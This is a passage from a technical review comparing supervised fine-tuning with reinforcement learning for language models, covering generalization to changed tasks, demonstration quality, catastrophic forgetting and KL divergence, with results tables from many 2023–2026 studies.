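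On COMET, a metric that uses a language model to judge translations, Qwen3.5 9B scored 78.0 before training. It scored 77.3 after SFT on translations, 76.9 after SFT with reasoning and 81.5 after RL. Gemma 3 12B started higher, at 82.5, and RL raised its score only to 83.1.

The test sentences came from the same dataset as the training sentences, so this experiment measures how well each method teaches a task but doesn't test how well the result generalizes. The reasoning demonstrations were also flawed, because An and colleagues kept DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but replaced its translation with the official one, so the final answer didn't always follow from the reasoning.

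It is also unclear how much a lawyer would notice RL's advantage. A legal expert rated 240 translations, and the ratings correlated at only 0.24 with COMET and 0.05 with ChrF, the measure that RL had optimized.

### Combining familiar steps

Some 2026 studies test whether a model can combine familiar steps in new ways. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, 2026) tests this on four datasets. In one of them, SCAN, a model translates commands such as "jump twice and turn left" into actions such as JUMP JUMP LTURN. One SCAN test requires longer sequences than any in training. Llama-3.1-8B got 11.9% of these right after SFT and 18.5% after further training by GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward. Giving credit for the right actions and the right pattern raised this to 23.4%. On the other three datasets, the pass-or-fail reward added 0.3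 to 4 points.

Chu and colleagues defined memorization as producing near-exact copies of training examples, but they measured only accuracy on changed tasks. Fu and Liu came closer to measuring copying by counting how often each three-token sequence in the models' wrong answers on two of the datasets had appeared in the training data. The SFT models' wrong answers contained more of the sequences that were common in the training data, so these models did tend to reuse familiar patterns.

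The SFT models could often produce the right answer too, but less reliably. Given ten tries at each long SCAN sequence, GRPO with the pass-or-fail reward and SFT both solved about 23.8% of the sequences. RL had mainly made the model more likely to give the right answer on its first try.

In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) had models carry out a series of insertions and deletions on a list or another data structure. Models trained with SFT did well on problems of the length used in training, but their accuracy fell sharply on longer ones. The accuracy of models trained with RL fell less. The demonstrations all followed handwritten templates, so they varied very little. However, RL on single operations alone led to little or no improvement on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions.

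*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026) reports a stricter test. When GRPO started from a model that had learned only single-step tasks through SFT, the resulting models solved at most 1% of two-step tasks in 64 tries. When the SFT data included 100 two-step examples alongside 450 single-step ones, the model solved 20.4% in 64 tries before any RL, and GRPO added only 2.1 percentage points. In this experiment, the ability to combine steps came almost entirely from the demonstrations.

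## Does the claim hold when the demonstrations are better?

The claim that SFT memorizes and RL generalizes doesn't hold as a general rule. SFT generalized to changed tasks much better when researchers varied the instructions, included reasoning in the demonstrations, trained for longer or supplied as many answers as RL uses. In several tests it matched or beat RL. It still did badly with poor demonstrations and with very small models, and in two of the studies the best demonstrations came from models already trained with RL.

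### How SFT teaches a model to ignore its instructions

In the card game that Chu and colleagues used, the stated card values never changed during training, so a model could succeed without reading them. Lin and colleagues suspected that this was why SFT failed when the values later changed.

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were trained on the card game and on Sokoban, using demonstrations that gave only the answer. There were 10,000 demonstrations for the card game and 3,981 for Sokoban, where each was a single move from a search program's solution. After training, both models solved over 90% of Sokoban puzzles with the usual commands and none with new ones. Early in SFT, they had mostly used the new commands correctly, but this ability faded as training continued.

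To see what the models had learned instead, the researchers built "fake environments". In Sokoban, the prompt told the model to write 1 for up, 2 for down and so on, but the scoring program accepted only the old words, so a model could succeed only by ignoring that instruction. Qwen scored 93% and Llama 90%, almost as high as on the ordinary version. The models could still solve the puzzles but had stopped following the prompt's instructions about which commands to use.

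Llama did the same in the card game, winning 68% of hands when the program scored it by the old card values. Qwen fit the explanation less well, winning only 1% of hands by the old values and about a quarter when face cards counted as 5 or 7. It seems to have used the new rule but played worse under it.

Lin and colleagues then varied the instructions in the demonstrations. Each Sokoban example used four random words as commands and explained them in the prompt. The card examples gave the face cards several sets of values. In Sokoban with numbers as commands, Qwen's score rose from 0 to 89% and Llama's from 0 to 91%, but both models scored zero in the fake environment.

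A penalty for moving away from the starting model worked less well. The strongest penalty raised Llama's score with numbered commands to 62% but lowered its score on ordinary Sokoban puzzles from 92% to 77%.

### Showing the reasoning

Varied prompts barely improved results on the test Chu and colleagues used, in which face cards count as 11, 12 and 13. Qwen won 6% of those hands without varied prompts and 7% with them. The new numbers are larger than any in training, and a demonstration that contains only the finished equation doesn't show how to find one.

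Lin and colleagues therefore added a chain of thought to the demonstrations. They first trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B, by RL on each task, then had it generate 16 answers to every training prompt and kept the correct ones. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that Qwen2.5-7B solved after each kind of training.

| Training | Sokoban, usual commands | Sokoban, numbers as commands | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, usual values | Cards, face cards 11–13 | Five cards |
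|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 6 | 0 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 | 78 | 7 | 1 |
| SFT, chain of thought | 100 | 80 | 28 | 95 | 86 | 26 |
| SFT, both | 100 | 98 | 40 | 96 | 89 | 29 |
| RL | 90 | 69 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 22 |

Adding chain of thought to the demonstrations accounted for most of SFT's improvement in the card game, but in Sokoban SFT also needed varied prompts. When the Sokoban commands were arbitrary symbols, such as an asterisk for "up", Qwen solved 22% of puzzles after SFT with chain of thought alone and 100% after SFT with both chain of thought and varied prompts, compared with 55% after RL.

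SFT's lead over RL is less convincing than its improvement over the answer-only version, because the RL runs were weak. The original models earned almost no reward, so Lin and colleagues gave them ten steps of SFT on the chain-of-thought data before starting RL. Even so, Llama solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL, compared with 99% after SFT. The Sokoban reward gave full credit only for the expert's own move, so it did little to encourage other solutions. In the five-card game, where Llama's RL run worked, the RL model won 37% of hands, compared with 23% for the best SFT version.

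For every method, the researchers also reported the checkpoint with the best average test score, so all the results are somewhat optimistic. They tested only two puzzles and two models. But the experiment separates the training objective from two features of the original demonstrations, the fixed prompt and the missing reasoning. Those features account for most of SFT's failures.

### Scores that fall before they recover

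Huan and colleagues used demonstrations with full reasoning, but SFT on mathematics still made their model worse at programming and following instructions. Ren and colleagues suspected that training had stopped too soon in earlier studies of this kind.

They trained the same starting model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions written by Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct final answers. After one epoch (one pass through the data), they saw much the same pattern as Huan and colleagues. They then continued for eight epochs. The table gives average percentage scores over three runs and the average length of the model's answers to the science questions in GPQA-Diamond.

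| Training steps | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | IFEval (instructions) | Tokens per science answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7 | 37.5 | 41.8 | 64.2 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 24.3 | 15.5 | 29.3 | 35.6 | 23,300 |
| 80 (one epoch) | 48.3 | 42.0 | 46.1 | 58.2 | 17,000 |
| 320 | 61.3 | 53.3 | 60.0 | 65.9 | 10,000 |
| 640 (eight epochs) | 66.0 | 54.5 | 63.4 | 68.4 | 9,000 |

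SFT on mathematics improved both instruction following and science performance after eight epochs. After one epoch, the same run had made instruction following worse and barely improved science, so a researcher who stopped there would have misjudged the effect of the training.

The answer lengths suggest that the dip occurred because the model learned to imitate the length of the demonstrations before it could use the extra reasoning. After 20 steps, its science answers were 23 times as long as before, and fewer were correct. In one geometry problem, an early version repeatedly detected that its approach had failed but never switched to a simpler one, and ran out of space. The final version made an arithmetic error on the same problem, found it by solving the problem a second way, and corrected it.

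The number of passes mattered more than the number of examples. With the same batch size and number of steps, eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 46.8% for one pass through all 20,480.

Longer training doesn't always help, though. With double the learning rate, held constant for 16 epochs, scores fell again late in training, even in mathematics. Some abilities also didn't recover in some models. Granite-4.1-8B-Base, a model from IBM, improved from 31.6% to 50.2% on GPQA-Diamond, but its IFEval score fell from 55.2% to 42.3%. More epochs wouldn't have fixed the problem with Lin and colleagues' answer-only demonstrations either, since their models trained for up to 15 epochs and lost the ability to follow new instructions in the process.

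### The same questions with different answers

Ren and colleagues next changed the demonstrations while keeping the model and training schedule fixed. One version removed the long reasoning from Qwen3-32B's solutions, leaving only the final step-by-step summary. Another used the same questions with human-written solutions from the NuminaMath collection. These solutions are often short and skip steps. A third replaced the mathematics questions with Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle about reaching a target number, again with long reasoning by Qwen3-32B.

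| Demonstrations | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Mathematics, summaries only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Mathematics, NuminaMath solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Countdown, long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

(The paper gives the starting model's GPQA-Diamond score as 44.1% in this comparison and 41.8% in others.)

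Even with the same questions and loss, a study that used NuminaMath would have found that SFT harms almost everything, and one that used the long solutions would have found the opposite. Ren and colleagues attribute the damage to the low quality of the NuminaMath solutions, but these also differ in style from the model-written summaries, so the comparison can't show how much of the harm came from missing steps and how much from unfamiliar writing.

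The long solutions could also come from a model outside the student's family. The smaller Qwen3-8B-Base reached 55.0% on GPQA-Diamond when trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and 48.5% when trained on solutions from Qwen3-32B.

The most surprising result came from Countdown. Training on its solutions raised the model's AIME score from 14.7% to 41.7%, even though they contain no science, no programming and hardly any mathematics beyond arithmetic. The solutions show a way of working in which you try a combination, check it, then go back and try another. This seems to have carried over to problems where the model already had the relevant knowledge. The same data raised the AIME score of InternLM2.5-20B-Base, a larger model that was weaker at mathematics to begin with, only from 1.7% to 2.3%.

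### What small models copy

Long demonstrations helped larger models more. Ren and colleagues trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the long mathematics solutions. On GPQA-Diamond, the 4-billion-parameter model improved from 14.6% to 37.9%, while the 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 14.3% to 9.4%. The smaller model also got slightly worse at AIME and programming. It still learned something, since it improved from 22.0% to 33.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.

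The model mostly learned to write at length. After eight epochs, its science answers still averaged about 28,000 tokens, three times as long as the 14-billion-parameter model's. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then wrote dozens of times that it would check the same three numbers, until it reached the token limit.

To find the source of the difference, Ren and colleagues measured how well each model predicted 11 of the demonstrations. The larger model's advantage was greatest on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which mark changes of direction in the reasoning. The small model predicted routine calculation fairly well, but not these changes of direction.

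These experiments mainly compare SFT runs with one another. Ren and colleagues also trained the 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using the same problems and number of updates, and SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests, for instance 63.3% against 51.2% on GPQA-Diamond. They warn against reading this as a general ranking. The warning is justified, because their GRPO run reached only 19.7% on AIME 2024, while Huan and colleagues got the same starting model to 55.7% with RL.

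The results therefore show that SFT on mathematics can improve other kinds of reasoning, but not that it improves reasoning more than a good RL run would. The SFT also made the models more willing to answer harmful requests.

### Giving SFT as many answers as RL

Hou and colleagues made the more direct comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using eight rollouts per problem, and tested it on 12 sets of questions about other subjects, including science, planning and everyday physical knowledge. RL raised its average score on these from 33.8 to 43.8 out of 100.

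For SFT, answers to the same problems came from two sources, the stronger model Qwen3-14B and the RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-7B itself. The experiments compared training on one correct answer per problem, about 15,000 in all, with training on as many answers as RL had seen, including 98,641 with wrong final answers.

| Source of the answers | One correct answer per problem | As many answers as RL |
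|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B only | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Half from each | 35.4 | 42.9 |
| 10% Qwen3-14B, 90% RL-trained model | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| RL-trained model only | 38.7 | 43.7 |

SFT came close to RL when its dataset matched only the correct rollouts. It equaled RL when the dataset matched all the rollouts, but only if most of the answers came from the RL-trained model. When all the answers came from Qwen3-14B, SFT scored about nine points below RL with one answer per problem and still seven points below with the largest dataset.

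The 90/10 mix beat RL by only 0.6 points, so the safer conclusion is that SFT matched RL. Each score has a standard error of about 0.4 from the choice of test questions, and Hou and colleagues trained each model only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. When they started from a different model, Qwen3-8B-Base, RL scored 42.5 and the best mix scored 42.6.

It's also unclear how much of the original gap came from differences in reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten options per question, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% before training and 45.7% after RL. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem, it scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score higher, so the model was probably failing to give its answer in the expected form. MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+ account for about 70% of the gap in average score between the RL model and that SFT model. The average may therefore measure,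 to a fair extent, whether the model can still answer multiple-choice questions properly after training on mathematics.

Extra data usually means extra computation, so Hou and colleagues tested which one had helped. They trained on a half, a quarter or an eighth of the answers for two, four or eight epochs respectively, which kept the total computation about the same. Scores outside mathematics were lower than with the full set. Training for three epochs on only the correct answers also did worse than training for one epoch on all the answers.

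Ren and colleagues had found the opposite, that repeating examples helped more than adding fresh ones. Their fresh examples were new problems with very long solutions, which a model may need to see several times before it can follow them, whereas the other experiment added further solutions to the same problems. Nobody has tested both kinds in one experiment.

### Rare ways of solving a problem

Hou and colleagues think that training on several solutions to the same problem helps because it includes more examples of methods that a model uses only occasionally. If a method appears in 0.5% of solutions, a dataset with one solution to each of 10,000 problems contains about 50 examples of it, while a dataset with eight solutions to each contains about 400.

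They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each solution, which produced a list of 138, including modular arithmetic, symmetry and proof by contradiction. A few were very common, but most were rare. The researchers counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times in a dataset, and larger datasets covered more of the rare methods. Models trained on the larger datasets also used the rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro, and got more questions right with them.

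Larger datasets differ in other ways too, so a further test compared a model trained on solutions that used only common methods with one trained on the usual mixture.

| Uses of rare methods | Trained on common methods only | Trained on the usual mixture |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, all answers | 455 | 550 |
| MMLU-Pro, correct answers | 40 | 108 |
| MMLU-Pro+, all answers | 431 | 589 |
| MMLU-Pro+, correct answers | 21 | 84 |

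This is good evidence that demonstrations of rare methods lead a model to use them, and to use them more successfully. It's weaker evidence that rare methods explain why SFT caught up with RL, because the test counts uses of the methods and doesn't compare the two models' overall scores.

Hou and colleagues also prove a result about a small transformer with one attention layer. Each question has $K$ correct answers, each linked to a different clue in the prompt, and the demonstrations mostly show one of them. Each test prompt contains only one clue. After SFT, the model almost always answers correctly if the answer for that clue made up at least $1/\log K$ of the demonstrations (about 14% when $K = 1{,}000$), but succeeds at most half the time if it made up $1/K$ or less (0.1%). After RL, the model almost always succeeds, because all $K$ answers earn the same reward.

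The proof may overstate how well RL works in practice, because it assumes that training can compute the expected reward exactly. A real run can reinforce a method only if some rollout uses it. The theorem is also about the share of demonstrations that use a method, and sampling eight times as many answers from the same model adds examples without changing the expected share. The theorem therefore supports the general idea that SFT does little to teach what rarely appears in its data, but it doesn't quite explain why more data helps.

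### Leaving out the hardest examples

One of the smaller datasets in the same study points to another explanation. When Hou and colleagues dropped every problem that the model had never solved during RL, about 10,000 answers remained. The model trained with SFT on these answers did better outside mathematics than the one trained on the larger set of 15,000.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines this effect in models that take both images and text. GRPO learns nothing from a problem if all its rollouts fail, whereas SFT learns from every example, including those far too hard for the model. Lu and colleagues propose that RL generalizes better partly because it skips the hardest examples.

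They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B name the object in each of about 10,000 photographs, eight times per photograph. They called a photograph easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all eight were wrong, and medium otherwise. Then they ran SFT on equal numbers of each kind and tested the models on new photographs and on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other artistic depictions of objects.

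| Training examples | New photographs | Artistic versions |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.3 | 57.3 |
| Easy | 79.2 | 59.4 |
| Medium | 85.5 | 58.7 |
| Hard | 85.3 | 43.3 |

Hard examples taught the model as much about photographs as medium ones did, but lowered its score on artistic versions by 14 points. Making even 5% of the training data hard lowered that score by 3.7 points compared with using no hard examples.

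Lu and colleagues found that hard examples produced larger updates throughout training. That follows from the SFT loss, which is highest for tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Some hard examples may also have wrong or ambiguous labels, which the model can only memorize.

A longer comparison used four tests that differed from the training data, two on naming objects and two on locating them in a picture. Average accuracy was 57.6% for ordinary SFT, 59.5% for GRPO and 61.1% for SFT without the hard examples. (The paper prints 62.1% for the last figure, but the four scores behind it average 61.1%.) On the photograph task, sorting the examples and then running SFT was nearly five times as fast as GRPO. The demonstrations were the datasets' own labels, so here SFT overtook RL without an RL-trained demonstrator. But finding the hard examples required the model's own attempts and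 a way of checking them, which ordinary SFT doesn't use.

The advantage over GRPO wasn't consistent. Most of these runs adjusted only a small set of added parameters. When Lu and colleagues trained all the parameters of the three-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 50.6% on artistic versions and SFT on medium examples scored 45.0%. Ordinary SFT scored 35.0%, so filtering the examples still closed most of the gap between ordinary SFT and GRPO. Naming an object also takes only a word or two, so these picture tasks can't show whether leaving out problems the model fails eight times would help when solutions are long. Those may be exactly the problems where a good demonstration could teach the model something new.

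## Why does reinforcement learning usually disturb a model's other abilities less?

RL usually disturbs a model's other abilities less because it trains the model on answers the model already tends to give, which changes its behavior less. Penalties for wrong answers and for drifting from the starting model seem to matter little. SFT can also preserve old abilities if it trains on the model's own likely answers, and in some experiments a lower learning rate was enough to preserve them.

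### Forgetting and learning

An RL-trained model can score higher than an SFT-trained one on an unrelated test either because it gained an ability or because the SFT-trained model lost one. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. In the mathematics experiment by Shi and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base was tested on SciQ, a set of elementary science questions. It scored 78.5% before training, 51.8% after SFT and 89.5% after RL. Of the 37.7-point gap between the two methods, 26.7 points come from SFT's loss and 11.0 from RL's gain.

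A fair comparison also has to account for how much each model learned, since a model that barely changes can't forget much. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with different settings and compared versions that did equally well on the new task. The new tasks were mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They measured forgetting with six unrelated tests, including tests of general knowledge and programming.

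As the RL models improved at the new task, their scores on the other tests hardly changed. The SFT models' scores on those tests fell more as they improved, and in mathematics even small gains came with sharp losses. SFT on chemistry caused the same kind of forgetting in larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

### RL's Razor

Many policies can solve a new task, and Shenfeld and colleagues argue that RL tends to find one close to the starting model. They call this principle RL's Razor.

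In the earlier example, a model gives correct answer A with probability 0.2, correct answer B with 0.3 and wrong answer C with 0.5. Any mixture of A and B solves the task. The mixture closest to the starting model keeps their original proportions, with A at 0.4 and B at 0.6. Its KL divergence from the starting model, averaged over the new model's answers, is 0.69. If every demonstration shows A, SFT pushes the model toward always answering A, which has a divergence of 1.61.

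RL favors solutions closer to the original model because it can reinforce only answers that the current model produces. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, with a pass-or-fail reward, policy gradient training converges to the closest policy that always succeeds. The proof requires a set of policies with a mathematical form that neural networks don't generally have. It also assumes that each update fits the correct samples almost exactly. With ordinary small updates, B would gain faster than A because the model samples it more often. But even a model that always answered B would have a divergence of only 1.20.

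### Does the distance predict forgetting?

To test this, the researchers needed hundreds of complete training runs, so they used a small image network. It learned to recognize clothing and to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. It answered the even-or-odd question by naming any even digit for an even one and any odd digit for an odd one, so 0 and 4 were both correct for a picture of a 6. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing.

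Forgetting followed the KL divergence between the starting and trained networks on the digit task, and the relationship was the same for SFT and RL. A simple curve based on this divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. How much the network's parameters changed accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on the measure. In the language models, the KL curve accounted for 71%.

In the most direct test, the researchers considered every distribution of labels that would always be correct for an image, calculated which was closest to the starting network's own, and drew the SFT labels from it. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL did. In another test, SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL's balance of learning and forgetting. Imitation therefore doesn't have to cause more forgetting than RL. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't explained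 why a shift on one task damages performance on others.

### On-policy data or the KL penalty?

In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, RL caused less forgetting even without the KL penalty that many RL runs use. Chen and colleagues tested the penalty's effect directly. They trained Llama and Qwen models on following instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the Countdown puzzle, then measured the average drop in score across the other two tasks, as well as mathematics and two safety tests. The SFT demonstrations were correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell shows the gain on the new task, then the drop on the others, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement.

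| Model and training | Countdown | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 25.5 / 36.4 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.2 / 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, REINFORCE | 7.5 / −0.8 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 17.8 / 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRPO | 60.4 / −0.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, SFT | 10.4 / 29.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 24.2 / 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, REINFORCE | 11.9 / −0.1 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, GRPO | 29.2 / −0.3 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 17.0 / 0.2 |

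Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. REINFORCE, an older policy gradient method, uses raw rewards in place of advantages, so when rewards are 1 or 0, the model learns only from correct rollouts. Models trained with REINFORCE usually learned less than those trained with GRPO, but they also forgot little. Shenfeld and colleagues got a similar result in chemistry. Training a model on correct answers it had just generated preserved its old abilities about as well as GRPO, while an offline method that penalized another model's wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

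However, the answers have to be resampled as the model changes. Chen and colleagues also tried SFT on correct answers sampled only once, from the starting model. When Llama-3.2-1B trained on MMLU this way, it lost 34.6 points on the other tests, compared with 28.9 when it trained on the larger model's answers. In Qwen models, sampling new answers at the start of each epoch largely prevented such losses, and the models did at least about as well on the new task as with ordinary SFT.

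RL's Razor does not easily explain why SFT on the starting model's own answers failed. The starting model's correct answers are samples from the always-correct distribution closest to that model, so a model that learned this distribution should have moved very little. Instead, the KL divergence was 39.3, compared with 4.1 after GRPO. The model must have moved well away from the distribution that produced its training data, as Qwen3-32B apparently did when Thinking Machines trained it on its own answers.

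KL divergence also predicted forgetting less well in these experiments, with a correlation of 0.52. For Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO on Countdown produced a divergence of 70.6 and no forgetting, while SFT on IFEval produced a divergence of 61.1 and 26.2 points of forgetting. But divergences on different tasks may not be comparable, and within each task GRPO had both the smallest divergence and the least forgetting.

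### Why mode-seeking can protect old abilities

Chen and colleagues used a simulation to show why RL need not cause more forgetting than SFT, even though reverse KL tends to concentrate on one cluster of answers. They represented old knowledge and the new task as two separate peaks in a target distribution.

When a model had only one peak, learning the new task meant moving that peak away from the old knowledge, and training with reverse KL caused slightly more forgetting than training with forward KL. With two peaks, one could stay in place while the other moved. Training with reverse KL did this with little forgetting, while forward KL took probability from the old peak and reduced the model's overlap with it by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two-peak case is probably the better analogy for a language model, which can already do many things. But reverse KL also caused forgetting when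 the new task was far enough from anything the model already did.

### SFT with a lower learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. Chen and colleagues found that lowering it reduced forgetting in SFT but left the model worse at the new task, even with more epochs. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) searched more widely over learning rates and batch sizes (the number of examples per update) and reached a different conclusion in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*.

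In Chen and colleagues' worst case, SFT on MMLU lowered Llama 3.1 8B's performance on other tasks by 38.5 points. A later study repeated this experiment with better settings, and SFT matched GRPO's gain on MMLU with essentially no forgetting. In tool use, a gentler SFT run with Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.0 point lower on the new task than the run that did best on it, but 9.3 points higher on the old tasks.

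Many developers would miss these settings because they choose whichever version scores highest on the new task. In chemistry, the SFT version with the best balance gained 34.6 points on the new task and lost 1.4 on other abilities. The version with the highest chemistry score gained 2.2 points more but lost 7.1 more.

On-policy training still had an advantage on questions from the US bar exam. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with a form of on-policy distillation whose teacher is a copy of the model that sees the demonstration in its prompt. At each method's best balance of gains and losses, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9, while distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. With losses limited to three points, SFT gained 7.3 points and distillation 18.5. Distillation also worked over a wider range of learning rates.

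A low learning rate can even do more damage to a model's other abilities in a short run. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base for one epoch on long mathematics solutions, its instruction-following score fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at their usual learning rate and to 40.5% at a fifth of that rate. Longer training at the usual rate eventually reversed the drop, so the slower run probably ended before the score could recover.

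Forgetting also remains common in practice. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average loss of 33.2 points in general abilities after SFT. One model improved its accuracy in mathematics from 40.6% to 65.0% but stopped following instructions about answer format. Joshi and colleagues likewise found most of the damage in tests where the model had to write code, solve problems or follow instructions, while multiple-choice scores were fairly stable. Some of the seemingly lost abilities may therefore still be present but harder to bring out.

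### Can RL restore what SFT damaged?

RL after SFT can reverse some of the damage. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (Jin, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reused Chu and colleagues' card game, in which the face cards change value in the test. Llama-3.2-11B's score under the new values peaked at 17.5% early in SFT, fell to 9.0% as SFT continued, and rose to 15.4% after RL. Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 19.7% to 17.1%, then returned to 19.7%. These percentages fit a test of 234 hands, in which case Qwen's fall and recovery would each amount to six hands.

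In a longer study, *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), Jin, Luan and colleagues started RL from many checkpoints along the SFT run. RL helped Llama only when it started from a middle range of checkpoints, where the model won roughly 40% to 80% of ordinary games. Outside this range, the rewards were too one-sided to guide training. RL also helped in a more realistic setting. Qwen2.5-7B's average on six tests outside mathematics fell from an early peak of 55.3% to 51.1% during SFT on reasoning data, and RL on mathematics brought it back up to 54.6%.

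Jin and colleagues conclude that RL mostly recovers abilities that SFT had damaged. Their comparison is somewhat unfair to RL because they identified the best SFT checkpoint by its scores on the changed tasks. A developer who doesn't know how a task will change can't choose a checkpoint this way, and the training loss didn't show when those scores peaked.

### What changes inside the model?

Both papers by Jin and colleagues also look for the damage in the model's weight matrices, the tables of parameters that transform its internal activity. Any such matrix $W$ can be written as

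$$W = U\Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are input directions, the singular values in $\Sigma$ are the amounts by which the matrix stretches each one, and the columns of $U$ are the corresponding output directions. Fine-tuning hardly changed the singular values, and restoring their old values had almost no effect on performance, whereas restoring the old directions had a large effect. When the researchers gave the RL-trained Llama the directions from its SFT version, its score under the new card values fell from 16.2% to 10.6%. The same replacement in Qwen lowered its score only from 19.8% to 19.0%.

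This is weaker evidence for the importance of directions than it seems. If the singular values barely change during training, restoring all the old directions nearly restores the old matrix, so the test mostly shows that undoing training undoes its effects. SFT and RL also rotated the directions by almost the same amount, so the amount of rotation can't explain why one causes more forgetting than the other.

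Restoring only the first 10 and last 5 layers of Llama recovered performance under the new card values, but Qwen showed no clear effect.

Shi and colleagues compared the features inside SFT-trained and RL-trained models. SFT quickly added many features that the starting model hardly used, and it lost some old ones. RL added far fewer, and the most distinctive ones kept changing until late in training. The pattern appeared in two Qwen models and a Llama model. Shenfeld and colleagues also found less internal change after RL than after SFT. They measured how similarly each trained model and the starting model represented Wikipedia paragraphs, where 1 means in the same way. The RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56.

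These studies describe what changed, but they can't show that the training objective caused it. Shi and colleagues attribute the differences solely to the training method, but their SFT runs used another model's solutions and a learning rate 50 times as high as in RL. Either difference could have produced more new features. Their method also examines only one middle layer and may miss important structures.

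### The objective, the data or the size of the change?

The evidence suggests that how much training changes the model's behavior explains forgetting better than any other single factor. The training objective matters least, since SFT on regularly refreshed answers from the model itself preserved old abilities almost as well as RL. The source of the data matters more, and students also forgot little when they learned from realizable demonstrators. But on-policy data isn't necessary, because models sometimes forgot very little when fine-tuned on another source's answers at a low learning rate. Sampling the model's own answers once and training on them aggressively also isn't enough to prevent forgetting.

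Changes in a model's parameters predict forgetting poorly, so researchers have to measure the size of the change in the model's answers. Joshi and colleagues found no noticeable difference in parameter drift between models that forgot a great deal and models that didn't. They didn't track KL divergence as a warning sign, so it is still unclear whether the models in their gentler runs forgot less because their answers had changed less.

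## Can a set of good demonstrations replace reinforcement learning?

A developer who has a strong enough demonstrator can sometimes skip RL. A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about a thousand demonstrations beat o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model trained with large-scale RL, at competition mathematics. But the best reasoning demonstrations came largely from models that had probably learned to reason through RL, and human experts who tried to write equally good ones failed. Human demonstrations have worked better for simpler skills, such as answering in a helpful style or filling in the arguments of a software command.

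### A thousand examples against human feedback

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on 1,000 prompts and answers, without the RL stage that InstructGPT had made usual for chatbots. Most of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, and the researchers wrote 200 themselves.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with other models' answers to 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer better or equally good 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RL from human feedback. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. They preferred GPT-4's answer the other 57% of the time. The other models started from different pretrained models than LIMA did, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RL.

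Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it what style to answer in. Their own tests showed some limits to training on 1,000 examples. Their model, LIMA, stopped following the prompt within three exchanges in six of ten conversations. Adding 30 sample dialogues largely fixed this, raising the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76%. With only 13 demonstrations of how to handle harmful requests, LIMA responded safely to six of ten malicious prompts. They also found it less robust than commercial products.

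### A thousand examples of reasoning

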